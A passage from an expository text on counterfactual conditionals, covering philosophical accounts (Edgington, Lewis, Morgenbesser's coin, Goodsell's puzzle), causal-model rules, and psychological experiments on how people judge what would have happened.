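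Edgington concludes that counterfactuals don't state facts. To accept one is to be confident of its consequent on the supposition that its antecedent was true. For most counterfactuals, the relevant probability is how likely the consequent was, given the antecedent, at an earlier time when the antecedent could still have come true. This accounts for Pearl's pair of sentences about Kennedy's killer. We accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, because we know that somebody killed him. We don't accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have, because in 1963 that was unlikely.

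Edgington also rejects the compromise that a counterfactual is true when the relevant probability is high enough. If the threshold is 99%, "If you had tossed a fair coin six times, you would have got at least one head" is false, because the probability is 98.4%. With seven tosses the probability is 99.2%, so the claim is true. Someone who knew that the probability was 99.2% would then have to be certain of the claim, when 99.2% seems the right degree of confidence. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B*, softens the compromise by calling a counterfactual "true or approximately true" when the chance of its consequent is very high. This works for the plate, but it doesn't explain why we should be half confident about the coin.

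If counterfactuals have no truth values, we need a new explanation of what makes arguments containing them valid. We also need an account of sentences that have counterfactuals as parts, such as "if the vase would have broken when dropped, then they should have packed it better". Moritz Schulz tries to keep both truth values and the probabilities we naturally assign to counterfactuals. On his theory, a counterfactual is about an arbitrarily selected world in which the supposition is true. For a fair coin toss, half of the candidate worlds are heads worlds, so we should be half confident that the selected world is one of them.

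| View | "It would have landed heads" | Counterpart in a causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | false | an equation that returns both heads and tails |
| Stalnaker | indeterminate | one u for heads and another for tails, with nothing to select between them |
| Stefánsson | true or false, but unobservable | a response type that the coin really has |
| Edgington | not a factual claim; be half confident | a causal Bayesian network, which gives only probabilities |

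### Why the credence isn't simply a conditional chance

The probability of B given A seems a natural measure of our confidence in "if A had happened, B would have". But for ordinary "if" sentences about what actually happened, Lewis proved in 1976 that no fixed proposition can always have this probability. Suppose that someone has rolled a fair die out of sight. Your confidence that if it landed on an even number, it landed on six should seemingly be one third. If this is your confidence in a proposition, it should equal your average confidence after finding out whether the die landed on six, weighted by probability. You will be certain of the "if" sentence if the die landed on six, which has a probability of one sixth, and reject it otherwise, so the average is one sixth instead of one third.

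The corresponding counterfactual, "if the die had landed on an even number, it would have landed on six", passes this test. If the die actually landed on an odd number, your confidence in the counterfactual should still be one third. If it landed on two or four, your confidence should be zero, and if it landed on six, it should be one. Your overall confidence should be the weighted average, ½ × ⅓ + ⅓ × 0 + ⅙ × 1, which is one third.

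Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, proves that, on his account of truth, the probability that a counterfactual is true can't always equal our confidence in the consequent on the supposition of the antecedent. For ordinary "if" sentences, Bacon (2015), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, shows that the two can match if the proposition that a sentence expresses depends on the available evidence. On that approach, someone who learns that a die didn't land on six can mean something slightly different by the same "if" sentence than they did before.

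Edgington points out a different difficulty. A driver misses his flight because his car breaks down on the way to the airport. He remarks that if he had caught the flight, he would be halfway to Paris by now. The mechanic has heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and replies that the driver would be dead. Assume that a rare chance event caused the crash and that the driver's absence had nothing to do with it. At takeoff, the chance of dying on the flight was perhaps one in a million. Yet the mechanic seems to be right, and our confidence that the driver would have died should be close to 1.

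Edgington therefore changes the rule so that we take the chance of the outcome given the supposition and any later facts, such as the crash, that bear on the outcome and that the supposition would not have affected. This makes the account much more like a causal model, because we need to know what affects what before we can choose the right probability.

### Morgenbesser's coin

Sidney Morgenbesser noticed a simpler case of the same kind, which Michael Slote reported in 1978. Loewenstein's *Morgenbesser's Coin* gives a version in which Susan presses a button that fires a single photon at two slits. A coin lands heads if the photon goes through the left slit and tails if it goes through the right. Nothing determines which slit it enters. Just before Susan presses the button, Lucky bets on tails, and the bet has no effect on Susan or the machine. The coin lands heads. Most people immediately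 agree that if Lucky had bet on heads, he would have won.

Lewis found this hard to explain. His test of similarity gives most weight to avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, then to maximising the region where two worlds match exactly, and then to avoiding small violations. Approximate similarity gets "little or no" weight, and he admitted he didn't know which. But giving it some weight doesn't settle Lucky's case. If Lucky bets on heads, a world where the coin lands heads matches the actual coin toss, while a world where it lands tails matches the actual result of the bet, because he loses there too.

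The probabilities alone don't determine which of these is right. With a fair coin, Lucky's choice is independent of how the coin lands and also of whether his bet matches it, so we could hold either fixed while changing the bet. Lucky would have won if we hold the coin fixed, but the coin would have landed tails if we hold the mismatch fixed. Some writers call any counterfactual that respects the probabilities "thin", and reserve "thick" for one that also reflects how the world works. Thin counterfactuals are the couplings that caused the trouble in Anna's trial. But here we know something we didn't know in Anna's case, which is that the bet doesn't affect the coin, so it is unreasonable to hold the mismatch fixed.

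Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, builds this into Lewis's theory by counting only matches in facts that the supposition doesn't causally affect, which include the coin's result but not the bet's. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes an approach that reaches the same conclusion with structural equations. No equation connects the bet with the coin, so changing the bet leaves the coin at heads, and Lucky wins. Lucky also wins under Beckers's rule, because the direct causes of the coin's result haven't changed.

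The repair is a problem for Lewis in particular, who hoped to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals. If we need to know what causes what before we can evaluate a counterfactual, the explanation is circular. Schaffer doesn't think the circularity is harmful. Causal modellers avoid it because they start from mechanisms.

### When the change reaches the toss

Now suppose that Lucky had pressed the button instead of Susan. This changes the coin's causal history, so on the causal account we no longer hold the heads result fixed, and the coin might have landed tails.

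Loewenstein thinks this shows that the causal account is arbitrary. We normally let an effect vary with its cause because we expect changing the cause to make a difference, but we don't expect that here, since the chance of heads is one half whoever presses the button. If the actual result counts when we change the bet, why shouldn't it count when we change who presses the button?

Causal models give different answers to whether a coin that landed heads would still have landed heads if someone else had pressed the button that tosses it. Under Barbero's rule, an intervention allows every chancy outcome downstream of the change to come out differently, so the coin might have landed tails. Under Beckers's rule, the answer depends on the graph. If who presses the button is a direct cause of the coin's result, that cause has changed, so the coin might have landed tails. If the person affects the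 coin only through whether the button goes down, the coin's direct cause is the same in both cases, and it would still have landed heads. Two modellers could therefore agree on every probability and disagree about the coin because only one of them included a variable for the button.

The second graph describes Loewenstein's machine better, since the machine responds only to the button. Beckers's verdict is therefore at least principled, because it follows from the rule that we keep the result whenever the machine receives the same input. Many people will still feel that a different press would produce a different toss. Anna's case is clearer, because the drug changes the input to her recovery.

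### Whether Lucky would really have won

Slote and Loewenstein both reject Morgenbesser's verdict. Loewenstein describes an ordinary way of evaluating counterfactuals: we go back to just before the supposed event, make the smallest change that brings it about, and let events unfold. If Lucky had bet on heads, the photon would still have gone randomly through one of two slits. It might have gone through the right one, so it is false that he would have won.

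Arif Ahmed has defended the usual verdict with an argument that Loewenstein discusses. If one event makes no difference to another, the second would still have happened without the first. Lucky's bet made no difference to the coin, so the coin would still have landed heads without it. Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, suspects that such reasoning assumes determinism, and repeats the charge against Ahmed in a reply, *Stuck in the closet*. The same laws and causes guarantee the same result in a deterministic world, but not in a chancy one.

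Loewenstein explains why we might fail to notice this. Most everyday events are nearly certain given their causes. If a basketball player's shot has a 99.9% chance of going in, it hardly matters whether we say that it would still have gone in if a spectator had sneezed, or only that it almost certainly would have. We may be carrying the habit of ignoring this difference over to photons, where it fails.

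However, *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell 2021) adapts some examples from Edgington to show why this verdict is difficult to give up. Suppose your rival wins a random lottery at odds of a million to one. If Slote is right, your rival would almost certainly have lost had you scratched your nose a moment earlier, so you have a reason to regret not scratching it. Or suppose a goalkeeper saves a shot by guessing its direction correctly. The striker thinks she would have scored if she had aimed the other way, but on Slote's view she has no right to think so, because the goalkeeper's guess might have been different too.

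These examples suggest that the two sides are asking different questions. Letting events unfold again shows what to expect from another run of the same situation, and a gambler should use that when deciding how to bet next time. The striker wants to know what difference her aim made on this occasion, so she has to hold the goalkeeper's dive fixed. Regret, blame and compensation concern particular occasions, so the causal account suits them better.

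Goodsell nevertheless rejects Morgenbesser's verdict because of a puzzle. Infinitely many isolated coins all happen to land heads, and one of them is a penny. A set of coins is mixed if infinitely many of them land heads and infinitely many land tails. If the other coins had been mixed, the penny would surely still have landed heads, since they don't affect it. But one coin can't change whether an infinite set is mixed, so "the other coins are mixed" is true in exactly the same possible situations as "all the coins are mixed". Assuming equivalent suppositions have the same consequences, the penny would still have landed heads if all the coins had been mixed. The same reasoning applies to every other coin, so if all the coins had been mixed, they would all have landed heads, which is impossible.

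Goodsell keeps the principle, which Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories share, that equivalent suppositions have the same consequences. He concludes that we can't say whether the penny would still have landed heads, or whether you would have won a bet that you declined. He also describes a distant computer that contains the infinite set of coins and prints YES if they are mixed. The puzzle then applies to the ordinary-sounding claim that if the computer had printed YES, my coin here would still have landed heads.

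A causal modeller can reject the principle instead. Mixing the other coins is an intervention on every coin except the penny, so the penny stays at heads whatever pattern the others form. Mixing all the coins is an intervention on the penny too, and the supposition doesn't specify which way to set it. The two interventions differ even though the same situations fit both descriptions. Kit Fine used a similar puzzle to argue against the principle, and Goodsell accepts that someone could use this one the same way. The drawback of rejecting the principle is that the answer to a counterfactual question can depend on which variables appear in the supposition, as well as on the situation it describes.

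## How people judge counterfactuals

Philosophers often defend a theory of counterfactuals by pointing to what most people would say, as with Morgenbesser's coin. Psychologists and linguists have tested these judgements by describing a small causal system to people, telling them what happened, and asking what would have happened if something had been different. If everyone's answers followed one rule, that rule would be a good candidate for what "would have" means.

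### Does a supposed change leave its causes alone?

Pearl treats a supposition as an intervention, which leaves the causes of the changed variable as they were. Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, tested whether people do the same. They told students at the University of Texas that A causes B, A causes C, B and C each cause D, and D occurred. Nothing else could have started the chain, so A must have occurred too. Asked what would have happened if B had not occurred, 79% said that A would still have occurred, and 80% said that D would still have occurred, as it would through C. Someone reasoning backwards would have said that A had not occurred, because A always causes B. Other students saw the same problem with "if A then B" in place of "A causes B", and only 36% of them said that A would still be true. The two versions together had 238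 participants.

In a simpler problem, 78 students at Brown University read about a rocket ship in which component A causes component B to operate. Asked whether A would still operate if B "were not operating", 68% said yes. When the question instead used the words "were prevented from operating", 89% said yes. Almost everyone in both groups said that B wouldn't operate without A, so they had understood which component was the cause. The answers probably differed because "not operating" leaves open why B has stopped, and one possible reason is that A has stopped.

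The psychologist Lance Rips compared Pearl's rule with minimal-network theory, which says that people avoid imagining worlds that break a causal law. According to this theory, if part A of a machine always makes part B operate, B can have stopped only because A did, but if A only usually makes B operate, B can have stopped while A kept running. Rips asked people about simple machines in four experiments published in 2010. *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences* (Edwards and Rips, 2012) reports that the answers fitted neither theory well but were closer to minimal-network theory.

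Edwards and Rips then tested the effect of wording. They showed 32 students diagrams of eight devices, each with four components that were all operating. Component A made B and C operate, and these made D operate, with links that worked either "always" or "usually". They asked some students what would have happened if a component "had not operated", and others what would have happened if it "had failed". Each answer scored 1 if the student judged that another component would have operated, −1 if it wouldn't have, and 0 if it might or might not have. On the questions where the theories disagree, the average was −0.27 for "had not operated" and 0.17 for "had failed". A repeat with 32 new students gave −0.25 and 0.27.

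The students' reasons differed too. In the first experiment, students in the "had not operated" group reasoned back from the stopped component to its causes in 65% of their explanations, compared with 32% in the "had failed" group. A failed component is presumably broken, so its failure gives little information about the components that feed it.

In the second experiment, the students picked the best explanation for why the component had stopped, and 61% of their choices fitted the rival theory. But that figure overstates how often people revise the causes. When links were unreliable, Edwards and Rips counted "A operated, but the connection just didn't work this time" as support for the rival theory because it breaks no law. Yet this explanation agrees with Pearl that A would have kept running, and changes only whether the connection worked.

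The effect of wording has held up, though these studies used small samples of students thinking about imaginary machines. *Inference and Explanation in Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rips and Edwards, 2013) reports that answers depended on whether the question said a component "had not operated" or "had failed", and on whether the links worked "always" or "usually". Sloman and Lagnado found in 2005 that people treated a change as an intervention when someone had prevented a component from operating, but not when someone had only observed that it wasn't operating.

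The order of the questions also affects people's answers. When Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013) asked people whether Dan would have died if Bob hadn't shot, the answers depended on whether people also had to consider what would have caused Bob not to shoot. Someone who has just thought of a reason for Bob not to shoot may realise that the same reason would have affected other people.

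### Two switches and a see-saw

Wording can also change which possibilities people consider. In an online experiment by Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, a hallway light has a switch at each end. The light is on when the switches are in the same position and off otherwise. Both are up, so it is on. Each participant judged one sentence of the form "If ..., the light would be off":

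| Supposition | Participants | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch A was down | 256 | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| Switch B was down | 235 | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| Switch A or switch B was down | 362 | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| Switch A and switch B were not both up | 372 | 22% | 37% | 41% |

A switch that isn't up is down, so the last two suppositions are true in exactly the same situations. On Lewis's theory, the sentences containing them should therefore get the same answer, and anyone who accepts the first two sentences should judge both true. This is because any closest world in which the switches are not both up is either a closest world with A down or a closest world with B down, and the light is off in all of those.

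Ciardelli and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing the facts a supposition calls into question from those it leaves in the background. "If switch A was down" leaves B in the background, so people assume B stays up. "If switch A or switch B was down" raises two suppositions, which people check one at a time. "Not both up" calls both switches into question, so people also consider the case where both are down and the light is on. In a causal model, the "or" sentence describes two interventions with the same result, while "not both up" doesn't specify an intervention. Neither does the visitors' wish that their taxi driver had gone elsewhere.

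The "not both up" sentence isn't simply harder to understand. When Ciardelli and colleagues changed the wiring so that the light was on only if both switches were up, 85% of participants judged that sentence true, compared with 95% for the "or" sentence.

However, they discarded 38% of the 2,299 responses in the main experiment, mostly because people misjudged a control sentence about both switches being down. Among the rest, nearly a third called the simplest sentences indeterminate, although a causal model makes them true. Some of these people may have thought that the other switch could move too.

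Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg used an easier scenario in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*. The twins Arthur and Bill are both on the left side of a see-saw, which would balance if one of them moved to the right. Each experiment had about 200 online participants, divided among four or five sentences. In the first, 98% of those who judged a control sentence got it right. About 64% agreed that the see-saw would be balanced "if Arthur or Bill were on the right", but only 22% agreed that it would be balanced "if Arthur and Bill were not both on the left" (both figures are calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model). This matches the result with the switches.

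But only about 25% agreed when the sentence began "if Arthur or Bill were not on the left", which also has "or". The word "not" seems to matter even when the sentence mentions one twin. When participants picked pictures of what things would look like, 11% included both twins on the right after reading "if Arthur was on the right", and about half did after "if Arthur was not on the left". Romoli and colleagues therefore think that "not" brings extra alternatives to mind, and that closest-world theories can be kept if they allow for this. That seems to explain the see-saw results better than an account based only on "not both". It doesn't fully explain the switches, where replacing "down" with "not up" in the "or" sentence lowered agreement only from 69% to 60%, although Ciardelli and colleagues had to discard 72% of the responses in that test.

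Romoli and colleagues also asked everyone who answered "indeterminate" in the first experiment what they meant. Of these, 77% said there was no right answer, and the others said they just didn't know it.

### Carrying over part of the luck

Rules about wording determine which change people imagine, but people also have to decide what to do about the noise. Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, propose that people do something between holding the noise fixed and redrawing it. Their model begins like Pearl's, by inferring the background variables from what happened. Each background variable in the imagined world then keeps its actual value with probability s, and otherwise gets a fresh value from its usual distribution. They call s the stability parameter. For a background variable U, the probability of a value u in the imagined world, before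 we take the supposition into account, is

s × P(U=u | what happened) + (1 − s) × P(U=u).

Their example is a smoke alarm that goes off when someone cooks bacon and annoys the neighbours. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), put these numbers on it:

- You cook bacon on half of all days.
- Bacon sets off the alarm if an enabling factor is present, such as the absence of a strong draught. Its probability is 0.67.
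- Something else, such as a roommate's cigarette, sets off the alarm with probability 0.2.
- The alarm annoys the neighbours if another enabling factor is present, also with probability 0.67, and something else annoys them with probability 0.2.

Today you cooked bacon, the alarm went off, and the neighbours were annoyed. The alarm stays silent on a bacon day only if both the enabling factor and the other causes are absent, so it goes off on 1 − 0.33 × 0.8, or about 74%, of such days. Given that it went off, the probability that the enabling factor was present rises from 0.67 to 0.67/0.74, or about 0.91. With s = 0.5, the model uses the average of 0.67 and 0.91, which is 0.79. (Rehder and colleagues give it as 0.78.)

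We can then ask what would have been true if the alarm had been silent:

| | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factor present, before considering the silence | 67% | 79% | 91% |
| Bacon cooked, if someone had disabled the alarm | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Bacon cooked, if we had simply observed a silent alarm | 25% | 39% | not possible |
| Neighbours annoyed anyway | 20% | 24% | 27% |

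With s = 0, today's events make no difference and we are forecasting an ordinary day. With s = 1, every background value is the same as today, which is Pearl's rule. Those values would set off the alarm again, so it could be silent only if someone had interfered. With values of s in between, an unexplained silence is evidence that you didn't cook bacon, but the fact that you did cook it today still carries some weight.

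Lucas and Kemp's equations are deterministic, and the draught is either there or not. An intermediate s means only that people will sometimes imagine the draught differently, not that the alarm works by chance. In the severity model, severity is the only background variable affecting recovery, so s = 0.5 would give Anna a chance of recovering without the drug of 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 53%. That may describe what a typical person would say about her. But if her severity was already settled, it is a poor estimate of what would have happened, because it redraws her severity half the time, as if she were a different patient.

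Lucas and Kemp justify redrawing by suggesting that the imagined world may have split from ours some time before the supposed event. An earlier split gives the background more time to change, so s should be lower. This makes more sense for a draught, which can come and go within an hour, than for a patient's genes.

### How well the model fits

Lucas and Kemp tested the model with stories about hormones in mice. Of the 111 people who answered the counterfactual questions, 47 missed at least one question with an obvious answer, so the analysis covers the other 64. Participants answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and Lucas and Kemp converted each answer and rating into a probability.

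In one story, two unrelated hormones are each present in "a very small number" of mice, which participants took to mean about 10%, and one mouse has both. Participants judged whether this mouse would still have had hormone B if its food had prevented hormone A. Pearl's rule gives 100%, because the food doesn't affect B. The average answer was 72%, compared with 46% from a separate group who knew nothing about this mouse's hormones, so people gave some weight to the mouse's actual hormones. But 46% is far above the roughly 10% of mice that have the hormone, which suggests that some people answered near the middle because they were unsure. The same uncertainty could account for some of what looks like a moderate s in the averages.

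Another experiment asked whether people treat an unreliable cause as if a hidden factor explained it. In one story, hormone C usually matches hormone A but does the opposite in a few mice. A second story had the same probabilities but said that a third hormone, B, causes the reversal. Participants were told that a mouse had A but not C, and were asked whether it would have had C without A. The average answers were 59% for the first story and 67% for the second, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that people think of noise as hidden facts, as in a structural causal model. However, the participants weren't consistent, because in the second story C would be present without A exactly when B was present, yet they thought C without A was more likely than B.

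One result counts against theories that allow only the smallest change to the actual situation. A mouse had none of three hormones. Two of them were very common, and either was enough to cause the third, C. People thought that if the mouse had had C, it would probably have had both of the other hormones, although one would have been enough.

The other result is evidence against the idea that people sometimes follow Pearl's rule and sometimes ignore what happened. In a chain of three hormones, B nearly always matches A and C nearly always matches B. One mouse had neither A nor B but did have C, so only the link from B to C behaved unusually. The question is how likely A and C would have been if someone had observed B to be present. Lucas and Kemp's model partly carries over the chance factors that affected each link, which makes A likely and C less so. Pearl's rule leaves A absent and makes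 C absent too, because C would again fail to match B. Ignoring this mouse makes C more likely than A. Participants judged A more likely than C, which no blend of Pearl's rule and ignoring the mouse can produce.

Across all six experiments, the best value of s was 0.53. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the average judgements, compared with 0.83 for the best blend and 0.21 for Pearl's rule alone. The comparison with Pearl's rule is unfair, because Lucas and Kemp applied the intervention reading even to questions that described an observation. They also refitted the data from Rips's 2010 experiments, where their model did no better than minimal-network theory, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.85.

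### Simulating what would have happened

Lucas and Kemp's model describes people's answers but not how people arrive at them. People may simulate the imagined events in their heads. Tobias Gerstenberg and other researchers tested this with video clips in which one billiard ball hits another, which then goes through a gate or misses it. Viewers judged whether the second ball would have gone through if the first had not been there. Gerstenberg's model simulates the physics without the first ball many times, adding small random disturbances to the second ball's path, and counts how often it goes through. Viewers were confident when the path led clearly through or past the gate, and less sure when it led close to the edge. Other viewers rated whether the first ball had caused the outcome, and their ratings closely followed these counterfactual judgements.

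The noise in this model represents the viewer's imprecise sense of where the ball was heading. The simulated balls follow deterministic laws, so a viewer who says "60%" can still believe there is one right answer.

Rehder and colleagues apply a similar idea to causal networks. Their "exogenous sampler" starts from background values inferred from what actually happened and changes them randomly, step by step. After a few steps the imagined world still resembles the actual one. After very many steps the starting point no longer matters, and the answer is an ordinary forecast. On this account, the actual world influences people's answers because they start from it and take only a limited number of steps, not because they choose a value of s. In the bacon example, 12 steps give a 29% chance that you would have cooked bacon if the alarm had been silent, between the forecast's 25% and the 39% from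 Lucas and Kemp's model with s = 0.5.

They tested this on 47 students at New York University. The story had four hormones, in which A usually causes B, and B and C each usually cause D. Every student made 23 ordinary predictions, then read about five mice with known hormones and made 22 counterfactual judgements and 11 judgements about what had caused D to be present or absent. The 56 judgements were enough to fit each model to each student separately:

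| Model | Students it fitted best |
|---|---|
| Lucas and Kemp's | 40% |
| Exogenous sampler | 29% |
| Sampler that starts from the observed hormones and has no hidden noise | 10% |
| Ordinary forecast that ignores the actual mouse | 21% |

One of the two models that infer hidden noise therefore gave the best fit for about 70% of the students. These two models fitted almost equally well overall, so the experiment doesn't show whether people mix or sample. The median s was 0.26, about half the value that Lucas and Kemp found. Most students had an intermediate s, but a few had an s close to zero and a few others had one above 0.75.

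Both models' predictions had correlations of about 0.95 with the students' average counterfactual judgements, but the average correlation for individual students was only 0.64. Some of that gap must be random variation, since single answers are less reliable than averages, but the models also made systematic mistakes. For two mice without hormone B, the models gave a fair chance that B would have been present if C had been absent, whereas the students seemed to keep B absent. C has no effect on B, so the students' judgement looks like the ordinary verdict on Morgenbesser's coin, where we keep whatever the supposed change doesn't affect. In all the counterfactual questions, students had to suppose that someone had observed a hormone to be absent instead of present, or the reverse, so the study doesn't show how they would have treated an intervention.

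### One rule or several

These results allow three readings.

People may all follow the same rule and give different answers only because their time and effort are limited. The exogenous sampler predicts that people's answers will stay closer to the actual world under time pressure and move away from it with more time. Rehder and colleagues note that their model makes predictions about time pressure, but they didn't test them. The prediction about extra time is odd, because someone who thought about Anna for long enough would stop taking her recovery into account. If extra time instead made people hold her severity fixed more firmly, that would support Pearl's rule, applied with the kind of imprecision that Gerstenberg's model describes.

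Limited computation can't be the whole explanation. "Had failed" is no easier to process than "had not operated", and both groups in Edwards and Rips's experiments saw the same diagrams, yet they gave different answers.

On one reading, people share a procedure and use the conversation to decide what to change and how much to carry over from the actual case. This explains why wording affects whether people revise the causes, as three sets of researchers have found. "Prevented" and "failed" suggest an intervention, while "observed" and "not operating" prompt people to look for a cause. This reading is also consistent with the effect of question order, if an earlier question suggests which causes are open to change.

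The evidence that context sets s is much weaker. Lucas and Kemp allow each background variable to have its own s, so their model could fit almost any set of answers after the fact. Researchers could test the claim by predicting s in advance. For example, they could give two groups the same probabilities, but tell one that the hidden factor is an inherited gene and the other that it changes every hour. A much higher s for the gene would support the claim.

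Rehder and colleagues' students all read the same story and questions, so context can't explain the differences among them. The differences could reflect lasting habits or errors in estimating s from a few dozen noisy answers. Testing the same people again with another story would help to show which. If each person's s stayed about the same, that would be evidence that people differ in how they use counterfactuals.

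One reading is that people use several rules to judge counterfactuals and that there is no single right answer. A fifth of the students were best described as ignoring the actual mouse, which is a different rule from giving it some weight. Most of the people who called the see-saw sentences indeterminate said that there was no right answer. The strongest support for this reading would be people standing by both answers after seeing that they had answered the same question in two ways. If they withdrew one, the inconsistency would look more like a mistake or a misunderstanding of the question.

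The simplest version of this reading, in which some people follow Pearl and others ignore what happened, doesn't fit the evidence. That version can't produce the answers about the chain of three hormones, and most of the students' values of s were spread between the extremes instead of clustering at the two ends.

The second reading seems best supported on the question of which causes people revise. It is still unclear how much luck they carry over into the counterfactual, partly because the experiments weren't designed to test judgments about real chance. Participants learned that one hormone "usually" causes another, which most people could take to mean that some unmentioned factor determines whether it does. None of these experiments compared the counterfactual judgments of people told that a hidden fact settled the outcome with those of people told that nothing did.

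The experiments also gave participants the causal diagram, whereas everyday questions come without one. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that people build rough causal models as they need them, and that these models depend on the person's goals and perspective. Two people who followed the same rule could then disagree about what a job candidate would have earned without an education, because only one of their models had an arrow from education to experience.
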